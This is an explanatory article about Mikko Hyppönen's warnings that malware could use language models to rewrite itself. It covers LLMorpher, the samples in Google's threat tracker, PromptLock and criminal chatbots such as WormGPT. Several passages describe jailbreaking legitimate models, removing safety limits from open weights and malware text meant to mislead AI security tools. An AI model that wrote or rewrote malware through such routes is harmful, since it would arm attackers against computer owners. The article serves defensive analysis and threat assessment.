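# Mikko Hyppönen's warnings about malware written and rewritten by language models

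## Mikko Hyppönen, malware signatures and code that changes itself

Mikko Hyppönen is a Finnish computer security researcher who has studied malware since 1991. Malware is software made to harm a computer's owner or act against their wishes, such as viruses, worms and ransomware. Since 2023 he has warned that a malicious program can call a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and program code, and have it rewrite the program's own code. Much security software recognises malware by what its code looks like, so it has nothing stable to match when the code is different in every copy. Virus writers were already working on programs that change their own code in the 1990s. Some years before ChatGPT appeared, Hyppönen expected machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) to take over this rewriting, though for a while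 he thought the prospect remote.

According to SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones*, Hyppönen was a researcher at Data Fellows for over eight years before it became F-Secure in 1999, and then spent 25 years as chief research officer at F-Secure and at WithSecure, which split from it in 2022. In June 2025 he moved to Sensofusion, a Helsinki company that sells drone-detection systems to armies and police forces, and a Sensofusion press release from June 2026 still lists him as chief research officer. So until 2025 he was speaking for a company that sold protection against the threats he described. He has been fairly open about this. In a podcast interview, The CyberWire's *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* (2022), he admitted that he hated the idea of making software companies liable for their bugs because one of them paid his salary. He still had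 a stake in the industry after moving to drones. The booking agency page Cyber Security Speakers' *Mikko Hyppönen* lists him as principal cybersecurity adviser to Elisa, a Finnish telecoms operator, and offers "AI Threats" among his topics. These interests don't make his forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what he reported from actual samples than to what he expected to come, and to take notice when he played down a threat that others in the business were advertising.

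### How a signature works

A signature is a fixed fingerprint or code pattern by which security software recognises known malware. The strictest kind is a fingerprint of the whole file, made with a hash function. This is a mathematical procedure that reads every byte of the file and returns a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common hash function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one letter of the file produces an entirely different one. The security company keeps a list of strings for known malicious files, and the scanner on a customer's machine computes the string for each new file and checks it against the list. Because for practical purposes no two different files share a string, false alarms are next to impossible, but the method catches only exact copies.

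A looser signature describes part of the code. It can be a sequence of instructions, perhaps with gaps that match anything, or a few fragments that must occur together. The analyst picks fragments that the malware's author is unlikely to change and that harmless programs are unlikely to contain. Such a signature still matches after small edits, and a good one covers a whole family of related files. But the looser the signature, the more harmless programs it will match.

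Either way, defenders first have to obtain the malware. By September 2022, when Hyppönen described the process to The CyberWire, machines did most of this work. Decoy computers attract attacks and collect samples, and other systems decode the samples, compare them with earlier ones, build a detection, test it and send it to customers. There are too many samples to process mostly by hand. In 2018 he said that F-Secure had analysed 10,000 to 15,000 samples a day before it used machine learning and up to 650,000 a day afterwards.

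Behaviour-based detection judges a program by what it does when it runs. A program that replaces every document on a disk with an encrypted version is behaving like ransomware, even if nobody has seen its code before. But the program must run, at least briefly or in a sealed-off test environment, before its behaviour can be judged. Some legitimate programs also do suspicious things, such as backup software, which reads every file on the disk.

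A harmless example shows the difference. Here are two short functions in the programming language Python, each of which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100:

```python
def total():
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, 101):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

```python
def total():
    n = 100
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The first loops a hundred times, adding one number on each pass. The second gets the same result, 5,050, from the formula n(n+1)/2, which works because the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on).

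Suppose a security company decided the loop was malicious and added its fingerprint to the list. Just renaming the variable `s` to `t` would defeat the fingerprint. A looser signature, for a loop that counts to 100 and adds the counter to a running sum, would still match after the renaming but would miss the formula, which contains no loop. The company would need a new signature, which it could write only after finding the second version. A monitor that checked only the result could not distinguish the two versions, because both produce 5,050.

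### Polymorphic and metamorphic malware

Polymorphic malware changes its outer layer, usually by encryption, while the core code stays the same. In the example, each copy would contain the loop encrypted with a new key and a small routine to decrypt it, so no two copies would share a fingerprint. But a computer cannot run encrypted code, so the loop has to reappear unchanged in memory at some point, and a scanner that checks then can use the old signature.

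Metamorphic malware rewrites its own core code with each copy while keeping its function. One copy would contain the loop and the next the formula. Unwrapping a copy does not help, because there is no unchanged original inside.

Both ideas are much older than LLMs. Regswap, a Windows virus from 1998, made copies of itself that did the same work with different registers, the small slots where a processor holds the values it is working on. This is similar to renaming a variable, and a pattern with gaps in the right places could still match the copies. Simile, from 2002, rewrote itself far more thoroughly. It took its own code apart and put it back together in a different form, sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. The code that did this made up roughly nine tenths of the virus.

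That proportion partly explains why metamorphic malware stayed rare. Its author had to supply every rule by which the code could change, and a rule that altered the function even slightly would eventually produce copies that did not run. Replacing the loop with the formula is one example of a rewriting rule. Some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, apply it automatically, but only because someone thought of it and wrote it in. An LLM can work without such a list. Given a function, it can often work out what the function is for and write another that does the same job. LLMorpher, a proof-of-concept virus that calls a language model, is based on this idea. From here on, "self-rewriting malware" means metamorphic malware that leaves the rewriting to an LLM. Attackers can use it to vary their code without building an engine like Simile's, but the model can also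 return code that looks right and fails.

*AI malware*, a blog post by the security company Expel, argues that behaviour-based detection has already solved the problem because modern security tools do not depend on the appearance of code. The principle is sound, as the two functions above show, but the claim is probably too strong as a description of what customers have on their machines. Security products commonly combine signatures with behavioural checks, and a signature can stop a file before it runs, which a check on its behaviour cannot. Rewriting a program may also change how it does its task, not just how its code reads. Experiments are needed to show how much detection survives in practice, and researchers have since run some on rewritten malware.

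### What Hyppönen expected before ChatGPT

In 2018, some security companies were already telling customers that criminals used AI. Hyppönen dismissed such claims as "marketing hype" in Computer Weekly's *Offensive AI unlikely in the near future, says Mikko Hypponen*. He said F-Secure had found no use of AI in any of the malware campaigns it had analysed, and he did not expect to see one any time soon.

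His reason was the job market. Most of the cybercriminals he had met through his work with the police told him that they had turned to crime because they could not make a living from their skills in any other way. They would have preferred an ordinary job and no fear of arrest. People who understood machine learning had no such trouble, since companies like F-Secure could not find enough of them and would bring them in from anywhere in the world, so he saw little reason for them to work for a gang.

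This is a fairly persuasive account of criminal gangs around 2018, but it does not cover intelligence services, which can offer a salary and legal protection for the same skills. The evidence from samples was also limited. Taking a malicious program apart can reveal machine learning built into it, but will not reliably reveal whether its author had a machine's help in writing it or choosing whom to attack. The argument also held only as long as the tools required specialists, as Hyppönen recognised. He told Computer Weekly that if AI platforms became widely available and easy to use, criminals would probably take them up, perhaps for phishing emails at first.

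A year later he thought this condition was close to being met. He had still not seen an AI-enabled attack in the real world. The closest thing was sabotage of defenders' machine learning systems. For example, spammers filled their messages with random English words until spam filters began to flag legitimate mail. But commercial machine learning tools were getting easier to use, and criminals would soon not need a computer science graduate to use them. In Computer Weekly's *AI-enabled cyber attacks a reality soon, warns Mikko Hypponen*, from 2019, he said the first attacks could come within a year. He expected these to be crude, but soon followed by malware "capable of rewriting itself to adapt to any obstacles it encounters".

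Hyppönen's theory stayed the same between the two interviews, but he revised his estimate of how hard the tools were to use. The sentence about rewriting also describes more than metamorphic malware had ever done. Simile changed its form without detecting whether a scanner had caught the last copy. Malware that adapts to obstacles would have to detect what had blocked it and choose a change that gets round the block, and Hyppönen had seen none that did this by then. In the same interview he urged companies to worry less about keeping every intruder out and more about spotting those already inside, and advised most of them to buy that service from specialists. F-Secure was one such supplier, but he said that was not his only reason for the advice.

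The year passed without the attacks he had in mind. The announcement of an online talk in May 2021, Security Delta's *Malware and Machine Learning* (2021), still includes the question of whether malware can reprogram its own code to escape detection. Kolkka, a student who wrote about the event in *George Orwell was an optimist*, names Hyppönen as the speaker. In August 2022 he told an interviewer, in SC Media's *Mikko Hyppönen*, that criminal gangs had still not begun to use machine learning. Besides the shortage of skills, he now gave a simpler explanation, that the gangs were doing well enough without it. He thought they would start within another year or two.

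A few weeks later he told The CyberWire that he was sure attackers would automate their campaigns within two years, including rewriting malware that defenders had begun to block. In the same conversation he said that the threat forecasting group he ran at F-Secure had correctly predicted that rootkits (malware that hides deep in a system) would become a serious problem, but acknowledged that it had called mobile malware a real problem about eight years too soon. The 2019 forecast looks like a milder case of the mobile malware error, plausible in direction but too early.

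In 2022, Hyppönen described a fairly modest system, in which a simple Python script or a standard machine-learning framework would watch for blocked files and adjust them. He did not mention language models. His employer, WithSecure, was more cautious about timing, at least for more ambitious kinds of attack. In December 2022, the Finnish communications agency Traficom published *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a report WithSecure had prepared for it. According to Global Security Mag's summary, the report found that attackers had used AI-generated content to deceive people but had not yet used AI to control the logic of malware, and that AI able to plan and carry out whole campaigns was likely within five years.

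OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before that report. By March 2023 Hyppönen was talking about language models by name. In an interview with an investment firm, Baillie Gifford's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023), he said that criminals could use them to rewrite existing malware into "undetectable versions". That is a fair description if it means undetectable by signatures made from the earlier version, but not if it means undetectable by any method, because a rewritten program that still encrypts a victim's files can be detected by that behaviour. Hyppönen also expected security firms to use the same technology to analyse and stop such attacks. He had been predicting malware of this kind, on and off, for four years, but he had not foreseen that a chatbot would be so good at understanding programs that people had written and at finding the bugs and security holes in them. All of that,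 he said, "happened much faster than I thought".

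## LLMorpher and other malware that calls a language model

SPTH, a pseudonymous virus hobbyist, emailed Hyppönen the first program of the kind he had been predicting. SPTH had already written a long list of experimental malware, including what Hyppönen called the first malware to infect DNA. In *Malware and machine learning: A match made in hell* (Help Net Security, 3 April 2023), Hyppönen described SPTH's new program, LLMorpher (also written LL Morpher), as the first self-replicating code that could use LLMs to make endless variations of itself. It was a proof of concept, a working sample made to show that such malware was possible. Hyppönen thought SPTH wrote malware simply because they could, with no apparent interest in stealing money or causing damage. He worried more about other people, since anyone could download LLMorpher from GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

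### How LLMorpher copies itself

LLMorpher is a virus that infects Python programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus searches the computer for other Python files and adds itself to them. It carries an English description of each of its functions and sends these descriptions to GPT, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. It then puts the code GPT returns into the next file, instead of copying its own code as an ordinary virus would. When someone runs that file, the process repeats with newly written functions.

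Suppose one of the descriptions were "add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and return the result". GPT might write the loop from the earlier example for one file, the formula for the next, and for another a method no analyst had thought to look for.

SPTH called this "a new form of metamorphism", which seems fair. Simile, the 2002 virus, contained its own rewriting rules. LLMorpher leaves the rewriting to a model on OpenAI's servers, and its author only has to state what each function should do. This makes the virus easier to write and allows its copies to differ much more.

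Simile could reproduce on a computer with no internet connection, whereas LLMorpher stops reproducing when it cannot reach GPT, for instance because OpenAI has blocked the account. LLMorpher's functions change from file to file, but every copy must carry the same English descriptions to send to GPT. A scanner can look for those descriptions and for the calls to OpenAI, so LLMorpher, as Hyppönen described it, still has stable features that signatures could match.

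### Three working samples and no known victims

Nine months later, Hyppönen's team had found three worms that use GPT to rewrite their code every time they replicate, according to TNW's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen's 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024). All three worked and were on GitHub, but nobody had found any of them in a real network. TNW did not name them. LLMorpher was presumably one, although it is strictly a virus because it attaches itself to files, while a worm spreads between machines on its own.

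In between, he had spoken more loosely. At the 2023 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, he said "We are now actually starting to see attacks using large language models", the journalist Maria Dinzeo reported. He went further later that year in an interview on Forcepoint's podcast, *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, saying that defenders were now seeing "real attacks done by our enemies". His examples were deepfakes and malware that uses an LLM on its own code.

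The evidence at the time supported the January 2024 statement. A sample that its author mails to a researcher is not an attack, and by Hyppönen's own account SPTH did not intend to hurt anyone. The remark at the RSA Conference could be true if he was thinking of scams with machine-written text. The podcast remark is harder to defend, because he named the malware. It was a spoken answer, and the transcript is full of mishearings (it has the malware "reroute" its code, presumably for "rewrite"), so perhaps it shouldn't be given too much weight. But a listener would have thought that self-rewriting malware was already attacking people. In the same answer he was careful to say that automated campaigns, in which software replaces blocked domains, messages and program files without waiting for a person, had not happened yet.

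### Writing malware, steering it and rewriting it

Later reports of "AI malware" often run together three uses of a model that have quite different consequences for defenders.

LLM-written malware may never contact a model itself. Every copy of the same build has the same code, so a signature for that code works as it always did. The difficulty for defenders is mostly volume, because more people can produce more malware in less time.

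Other malware calls a language model while it runs to get commands or a short piece of code to execute. The program itself stays the same, so a signature can match it, but an analyst who takes it apart finds a request to the model where the commands would normally be. The program's behavior on a given machine depends partly on the model's reply.

Only self-rewriting malware, such as LLMorpher, includes the model's reply in the next version of its own code, and Hyppönen's 2023 warning was about this use. One program can combine all of these uses, but evidence for one does not establish another.

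The confusion is easy to find in the press. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, reported that Google had discovered "at least five malware families that use AI to reinvent themselves". Google had listed five families (groups of closely related programs), but only one of them rewrites itself.

### What Google found

That list comes from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in November 2025. The group published further editions in February and May 2026. The table sorts the malware in these three editions by what the language model does.

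| Malware | Edition | Role of the model | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Self-rewriting: Gemini, Google's model, rewrites the program's code | No, experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Supplies commands while the malware runs | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | AI tools already on the victim's machine search it for passwords and keys | Yes |
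| PROMPTLOCK | November 2025 | Writes scripts that the ransomware then runs | No, proof of concept |
| FRUITSHELL | November 2025 | None of the three: the malware contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Writes the code for a second stage while the malware runs | Probably not, likely a proof of concept |
| COINBAIT | February 2026 | LLM-written: helped to build a fake cryptocurrency site | Yes |
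| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Chooses taps and swipes on an Android phone | Google named no victims |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | LLM-written: produced harmless-looking filler code | Yes, in Ukraine |

PROMPTFLUX is the only entry that fits the 2023 warning. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in early June 2025. It poses as an installer and has Gemini rewrite its source code. One variant was meant to do this every hour, with each new version containing everything needed to repeat the process. LLMorpher changes when it copies itself into another file, whereas PROMPTFLUX was meant to change on a machine it had already infected, so a signature might stop matching the same infection within hours.

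PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had switched off the function that would update the program and had limited its calls to Gemini. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a victim's device or network in that state, and disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it. The file names suggested that the author was after money and had no particular victims in mind. That makes PROMPTFLUX more malicious in intent than LLMorpher but less functional, since the three samples Hyppönen counted did work.

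Malware that gets commands from a language model has been used in real attacks. In June 2025 Google saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, use PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first time the company had observed malware calling an LLM in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. In the background it requests commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model that writes code, and runs them without checking them. The commands collect documents and details of the computer, which PROMPTSTEAL then sends to the attackers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG.

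In the summary of its November edition, Google wrote that attackers were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as malware that calls an LLM while running. Of the two, only PROMPTSTEAL had been used in active operations. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably have concluded that both had, and that attackers were using self-rewriting programs against people in 2025.

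HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, is a borderline case. It sends Gemini a fixed request and gets back the source code of a small program, which it compiles and runs in memory. That program then downloads further malware. Gemini writes this part of the attack anew each time, but the program that sends the request does not change, and Google Threat Intelligence Group said that HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. One account had uploaded all the samples to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many scanners, and the samples showed only small changes from one to the next. From this and other signs, Google inferred that HONESTCUE was the work of a single developer or small group, probably still testing the idea.

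In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group mistakenly attributes PROMPTFLUX's self-modification to HONESTCUE in a sentence about earlier findings. Anyone who reads only that sentence will count one self-rewriting family too many. The table in the same edition correctly lists "dynamic modification" for PROMPTFLUX and payload generation for HONESTCUE.

### ESET, Kaspersky and the spread of LLM-written malware

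The Slovak security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY and described it in its threat report for December 2025 to May 2026 as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running, according to *Agentic AI arms cyber attackers to up their game* (Tredger, 2026). The malware sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe, but Gemini does not change the malware's code. The first published accounts described PROMPTSPY using these instructions to stay in the list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal is not fixed in the program and concluded that the developers had probably built it for other tasks as well. Google found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

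The same goes for CLOSEDQUORUM, described in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. LLMorpher's weakness was its dependence on a single provider. CLOSEDQUORUM depends less on any one provider because it uses several, but it still uses their models to make decisions.

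In its main finding of 2026, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that LLMs were generating substantial portions of malicious software, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). This finding belongs in the LLM-written class. It indicates how attackers now work, but it doesn't support the idea that their programs rewrite themselves.

The American security firm Arctic Wolf also found in 2026 that attackers routinely used AI to write malware, but it could link only 1.4% of such malware to known targeted attacks. Analysts look for clues in the code that a model wrote it. In CANFAIL, which Russia-linked attackers used on Ukrainian organisations, Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments explaining that certain blocks of code were not in use. Another malware program, LONGSTREAM, checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time, which was irrelevant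 to its purpose. Google took both as signs that an attacker had asked a model for filler code. Attackers who clean up a model's code leave fewer such clues, so counts of LLM-written malware are probably too low.

### How much of the warning has come true

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is the broadest attempt to measure what AI-enabled malware reaches victims. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI, however slight, and found 12 of them on customers' machines. Most of the 12 were builds of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe an LLM partly wrote. The most widespread was a fake recipe-finding app that reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 discussed it mainly as an example of criminals exploiting AI's popularity. Unit 42 did not describe any of the 12 as rewriting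 its own code. Much of the rest of the collection consisted of proofs of concept and samples that companies had used to test their own defences.

The study's evidence is less recent than its title suggests. The data come only from the machines of Palo Alto's customers and run from December 2024 to June 2025, the month when Google identified PROMPTFLUX, so they can't show what happened in 2026. The 3% depends on how many demonstrations and test files the researchers happened to collect, so it is not an estimate of how much AI-related malware is in circulation. The study does support the narrower point that a large number of samples in public archives is poor evidence of attacks.

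The best evidence for 2026 is Google's, and neither the February nor the May edition reports self-rewriting malware on a victim's machine. This absence is some evidence but not conclusive, because Google is well placed to notice a program that sends its code to Gemini but less so to notice one that uses a model on a criminal's own server. On this evidence, Hyppönen was right in 2023 that an LLM could rewrite a working virus, and PROMPTFLUX shows that somebody with apparently criminal aims tried to build on the idea. Self-rewriting malware spreading among victims, the part of his warning that matters to most people, had not been documented by May 2026.

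One likely reason is that attackers can get much of the benefit more simply. They can have a model rewrite a program before they send it out, so that victims receive different versions without the malware contacting a model, and they can discard versions that do not run. FunkSec's developer produced at least seven builds in six days in January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 took as a sign of help from an LLM. In September 2026, *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* (Antipov, 2026) described an automatic cycle in which AI rewrites malware that Kaspersky has caught and tries again. If the model runs on the attacker's side, the malware does not rewrite itself the way LLMorpher does, but the cycle would come close to Hyppönen's 2022 prediction that attackers would automate the rewriting of blocked files.

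## Closed, open and criminal language models

Hyppönen regards LLMorpher's dependence on OpenAI as a defence, and he thinks downloadable models will remove this defence. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's online service, so the maker can refuse or block them. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, then run and alter it on their own machine. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Hyppönen usually says "open source" and talks about having the code, but an attacker needs the weights.

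He has made the argument in pieces: in his 2023 article on LLMorpher, in the TNW interview of January 2024, and in a conversation at WithSecure's 2024 conference, published as heise online's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems*. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-rewriting malware needs a language model.
2. The maker of a closed model can block anyone who uses it for malware.
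3. Nobody can block an attacker who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own machine or server.
4. An attacker who has the model's files can also remove its safety limits.
5. So the release of a powerful open-weight model takes away a way of stopping such malware.

Hyppönen told TNW that blocking was possible because the best code-writing systems were closed. The gap between open and closed models has since narrowed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that recent open models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. LLMorpher needed only the GPT of early 2023, which open models surpassed long ago, so anyone who wants to build another LLMorpher can probably do it without a closed model.

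Hyppönen told heise online that he saw no way to stop people from removing safety limits. He suggested a hybrid in which users could download and customise part of the system, while the guardrails would stay online, where users could not change them. He doubted that it would work or that people would be happy with it. His doubt seems justified, because users could disconnect the guardrails if the downloaded part can answer questions by itself. Otherwise the maker still controls the model, so it is not really open.

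In the same interview he said, without giving figures, that many of the models criminals used were built on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets people download under a licence with some restrictions. He thought Llama was the best open model at the time, and pointed out that criminals don't care about licences. He recalled that Meta had at first given Llama only to researchers, some of whom passed it on immediately.

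WithSecure, Hyppönen's employer, was by then selling a product that ran on Claude Haiku, a closed model, so it had some stake in the question. Still, he said "I love open source" and called the choice between open and closed AI a tough nut to crack. A year earlier he had spoken more favourably of OpenAI. In a talk reported by the Dutch-language magazine Computable, he said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given up plans for open source because of the risks, such as a government like North Korea's getting hold of very advanced AI. TNW added a commercial reason, that OpenAI would lose income to copycats.

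### How far blocking works

Blocking an account works best against a program like LLMorpher that has already escaped. If a thousand infected computers all use the same OpenAI account, OpenAI can close it and stop the virus from reproducing on every one of them, even where no scanner has found it, which a signature cannot do. The company also sees the requests, so it has a chance to notice the malware. Both advantages disappear when the attacker runs the model.

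But an account is easy to replace. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a 2023 study of four criminal forums by the British security company Sophos, found stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale more often than it found new ways around the model's limits. Sophos was not sure what buyers wanted the accounts for, though one possibility was running their own queries. Stolen accounts make blocking harder because the provider has to tell the thief's requests from the owner's. For example, PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that Russian hackers used in Ukraine, reached its model through Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and Google thought it was probably using stolen access keys. Although the model was open-weight, Hugging Face could still refuse the requests.

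Blocking therefore makes the attacker's work harder and interrupts malware that is already running, but it does not keep a determined attacker away from closed models for long. It is even less effective when the attacker has a model rewrite a program before sending it out, because the provider then sees only a request for help with code. The provider has to judge from that request whether the code is malicious, and people can disguise requests or use a jailbreak, which is wording that bypasses a model's safety training.

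According to Cisco Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, many criminals prefer to jailbreak legitimate models. The larger downloadable models need more computing power than most people have at home, and many of the products sold to criminals are frauds. Jailbreaking weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but it also means that many criminals still use services whose operators can detect and ban them.

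### PromptLock and the server behind it

In 2023 Hyppönen said attackers would "probably" embed downloadable models in malware eventually. PromptLock, which ESET researchers found on VirusTotal in August 2025 and announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, looked like a step in that direction. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. Hyppönen had used OpenAI as his example of a company that kept its models closed.

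PromptLock would contact a server running the model instead of containing the model itself because, as ESET explained to The Hacker News (2025), the model's files could run to several gigabytes. Copying that much data onto a victim's computer would be conspicuous, and an ordinary office machine might struggle to run the model.

This matters for Hyppönen's third step. OpenAI could not take gpt-oss-20b away from an attacker who had downloaded it, so no single company could stop every copy of the malware at once. But if the malware has to call a server, defenders can still cut it off from the model by blocking the server's address or getting the hosting company to shut the server down. They have done this for years with the servers that criminals use to control ordinary malware. Blocking or shutting down a server is slower than having OpenAI close an account because somebody must first find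 the server, and the attacker can set up another.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype built by a team at New York University's engineering school. The team contacted ESET to explain this, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the researchers had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during routine testing without marking it as academic work. ESET had already said that it had seen no attacks using the program, which it thought was probably a proof of concept or unfinished.

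The paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) tested whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish. Its lead author was the doctoral candidate Md Raz, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*. In the experiments, the model examined a computer's files, chose which to target, wrote the attack scripts and drafted a ransom note to suit the victim. Raz and his colleagues concluded that this was possible "even with modest open-weight models". They worked under controlled conditions and left out several things a real attack would need, including ways to spread through a network and to stay on a machine.

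The experiment supports Hyppönen's worry about what downloadable models can do, but it doesn't show that criminals are using them this way. PromptLock also did not rewrite its own code. NYU Tandon's description of each attack as unique applies to the scripts, not to the program that runs them.

### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT is a better starting point for evidence about criminals. Its maker advertised the chatbot on Hack Forums, an English-language site popular with novice hackers, as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. Sancho and Ciancaglini, of the security company Trend Micro, traced the first announcement to March 2023, and the service opened that summer. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed the maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, for Krebs on Security (2023). Licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros, and the maker said roughly 200 customers had paid.

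WormGPT's maker said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, and that his large data set made it special. Unit 42 later reported the claim that this data included malware code and phishing templates. But the maker admitted to Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

WormGPT did not last long. In August 2023 its maker said he had started to block requests about ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and soon afterwards he closed the service, blaming the press attention. Sophos found one customer complaining that his licence had stopped working and others who said the service had been a scam. Although WormGPT was built on an open model, its customers, like ChatGPT's, used it through somebody else's service, which the owner could restrict or switch off.

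According to the Nordic Business Forum's summary, Hyppönen told a business conference that autumn that criminals used "rogue versions of generative AI" to write malware and phishing emails. The quoted words are from the summary, which names no product. The phrase lumps together tools with an important difference in who can take them away from a criminal.

A purpose-built criminal model has had extra training on malicious material, as WormGPT supposedly had. If such a model exists, its seller can withdraw it. Cisco Talos tried to buy access to one called FraudGPT and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a "crack" to get past the login page. Other would-be customers told Talos that the same person had cheated them too.

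Other products are legitimate models under a new name. The seller adds instructions that get round the model's limits and charges for access. TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans* reported that researchers at the security company Cato Networks had prompted a chatbot called keanu-WormGPT and found from its replies that it was running on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Its creator then added instructions to keep this out of later replies. xAI can cut off such a product by closing the seller's account. Cato found another WormGPT running on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. This version is harder to stop because Mistral has published the model's weights.

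An uncensored model has no trained refusals or filters that block harmful requests. Cisco Talos cites Llama 2 Uncensored, which a user can download and run with a free program. Nobody can withdraw it, and there is no seller who could be arrested or cheat the user. Hyppönen's argument is about this kind of model. The example also partly supports his remark about Llama, though neither the original WormGPT nor the two successors that Cato identified were reported to use Llama.

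### What criminals made of these tools

In 2023 many criminals were unimpressed by language models. Sophos studied four forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Users called language models overrated and unsuitable for writing malware, and some worried that security software would detect machine-written code more easily. Sophos found only a few attempts at malware, none of them novel or sophisticated. It warned that the posts did not represent all criminals, and more skilled ones may well keep their methods to themselves.

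By late 2025 the products were better and cheaper. Unit 42 examined WormGPT 4, which sellers began advertising that September for $50 a month or $220 for life, and KawaiiGPT, a free tool it had first seen in July. In Unit 42's tests, both produced working malicious code, though some was rudimentary. WormGPT 4's channel on the messaging app Telegram had 571 subscribers, and KawaiiGPT's developers reported more than 500 registered users. WormGPT 4's developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking someone else's.

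Unit 42 called such tools "a new baseline for digital risk" and concluded that attackers were actively using them. Its tests show what the tools can write, and the subscriber numbers show some interest, but neither is evidence that WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT was used in a particular attack. A few hundred subscribers is also a small number if the tools are supposed to be transforming cybercrime, and some are presumably researchers and journalists. The trade in criminal chatbots has lasted longer than the sceptics of 2023 might have expected, but it is weak evidence for Hyppönen's argument because a good part of it seems to consist of frauds and resold commercial models.

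### Removing hacking skills before release

If anyone can strip the safety limits from an open-weight model, its maker might do better to leave out the dangerous knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal would have had little to remove. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

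Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the model whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 4 November is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot's cuts also did not limit its competitors' models. By its own count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7%.

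The method has an advantage over trained refusals, which a user can remove to reach knowledge the model already has. To restore what Moonshot left out, a user would have to train the model on it. The method probably makes little difference to self-rewriting malware, though, because rewriting a program while keeping its function is ordinary programming, and Moonshot did not want to make K3.1 Pro worse at that. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading closed models.

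### What defenders get from open models

Defenders need these models too, and closed ones don't always suit them. A company that wants to check its own software for flaws may not want to send the code to an outside provider. Hyppönen told heise online that WithSecure's guidelines kept him from giving AI systems internal documents or the source code of its products. An open model running on the company's own machines can check the code without sending it elsewhere. A closed model may also refuse to help an analyst study a virus, because the request looks much like one from a virus writer.

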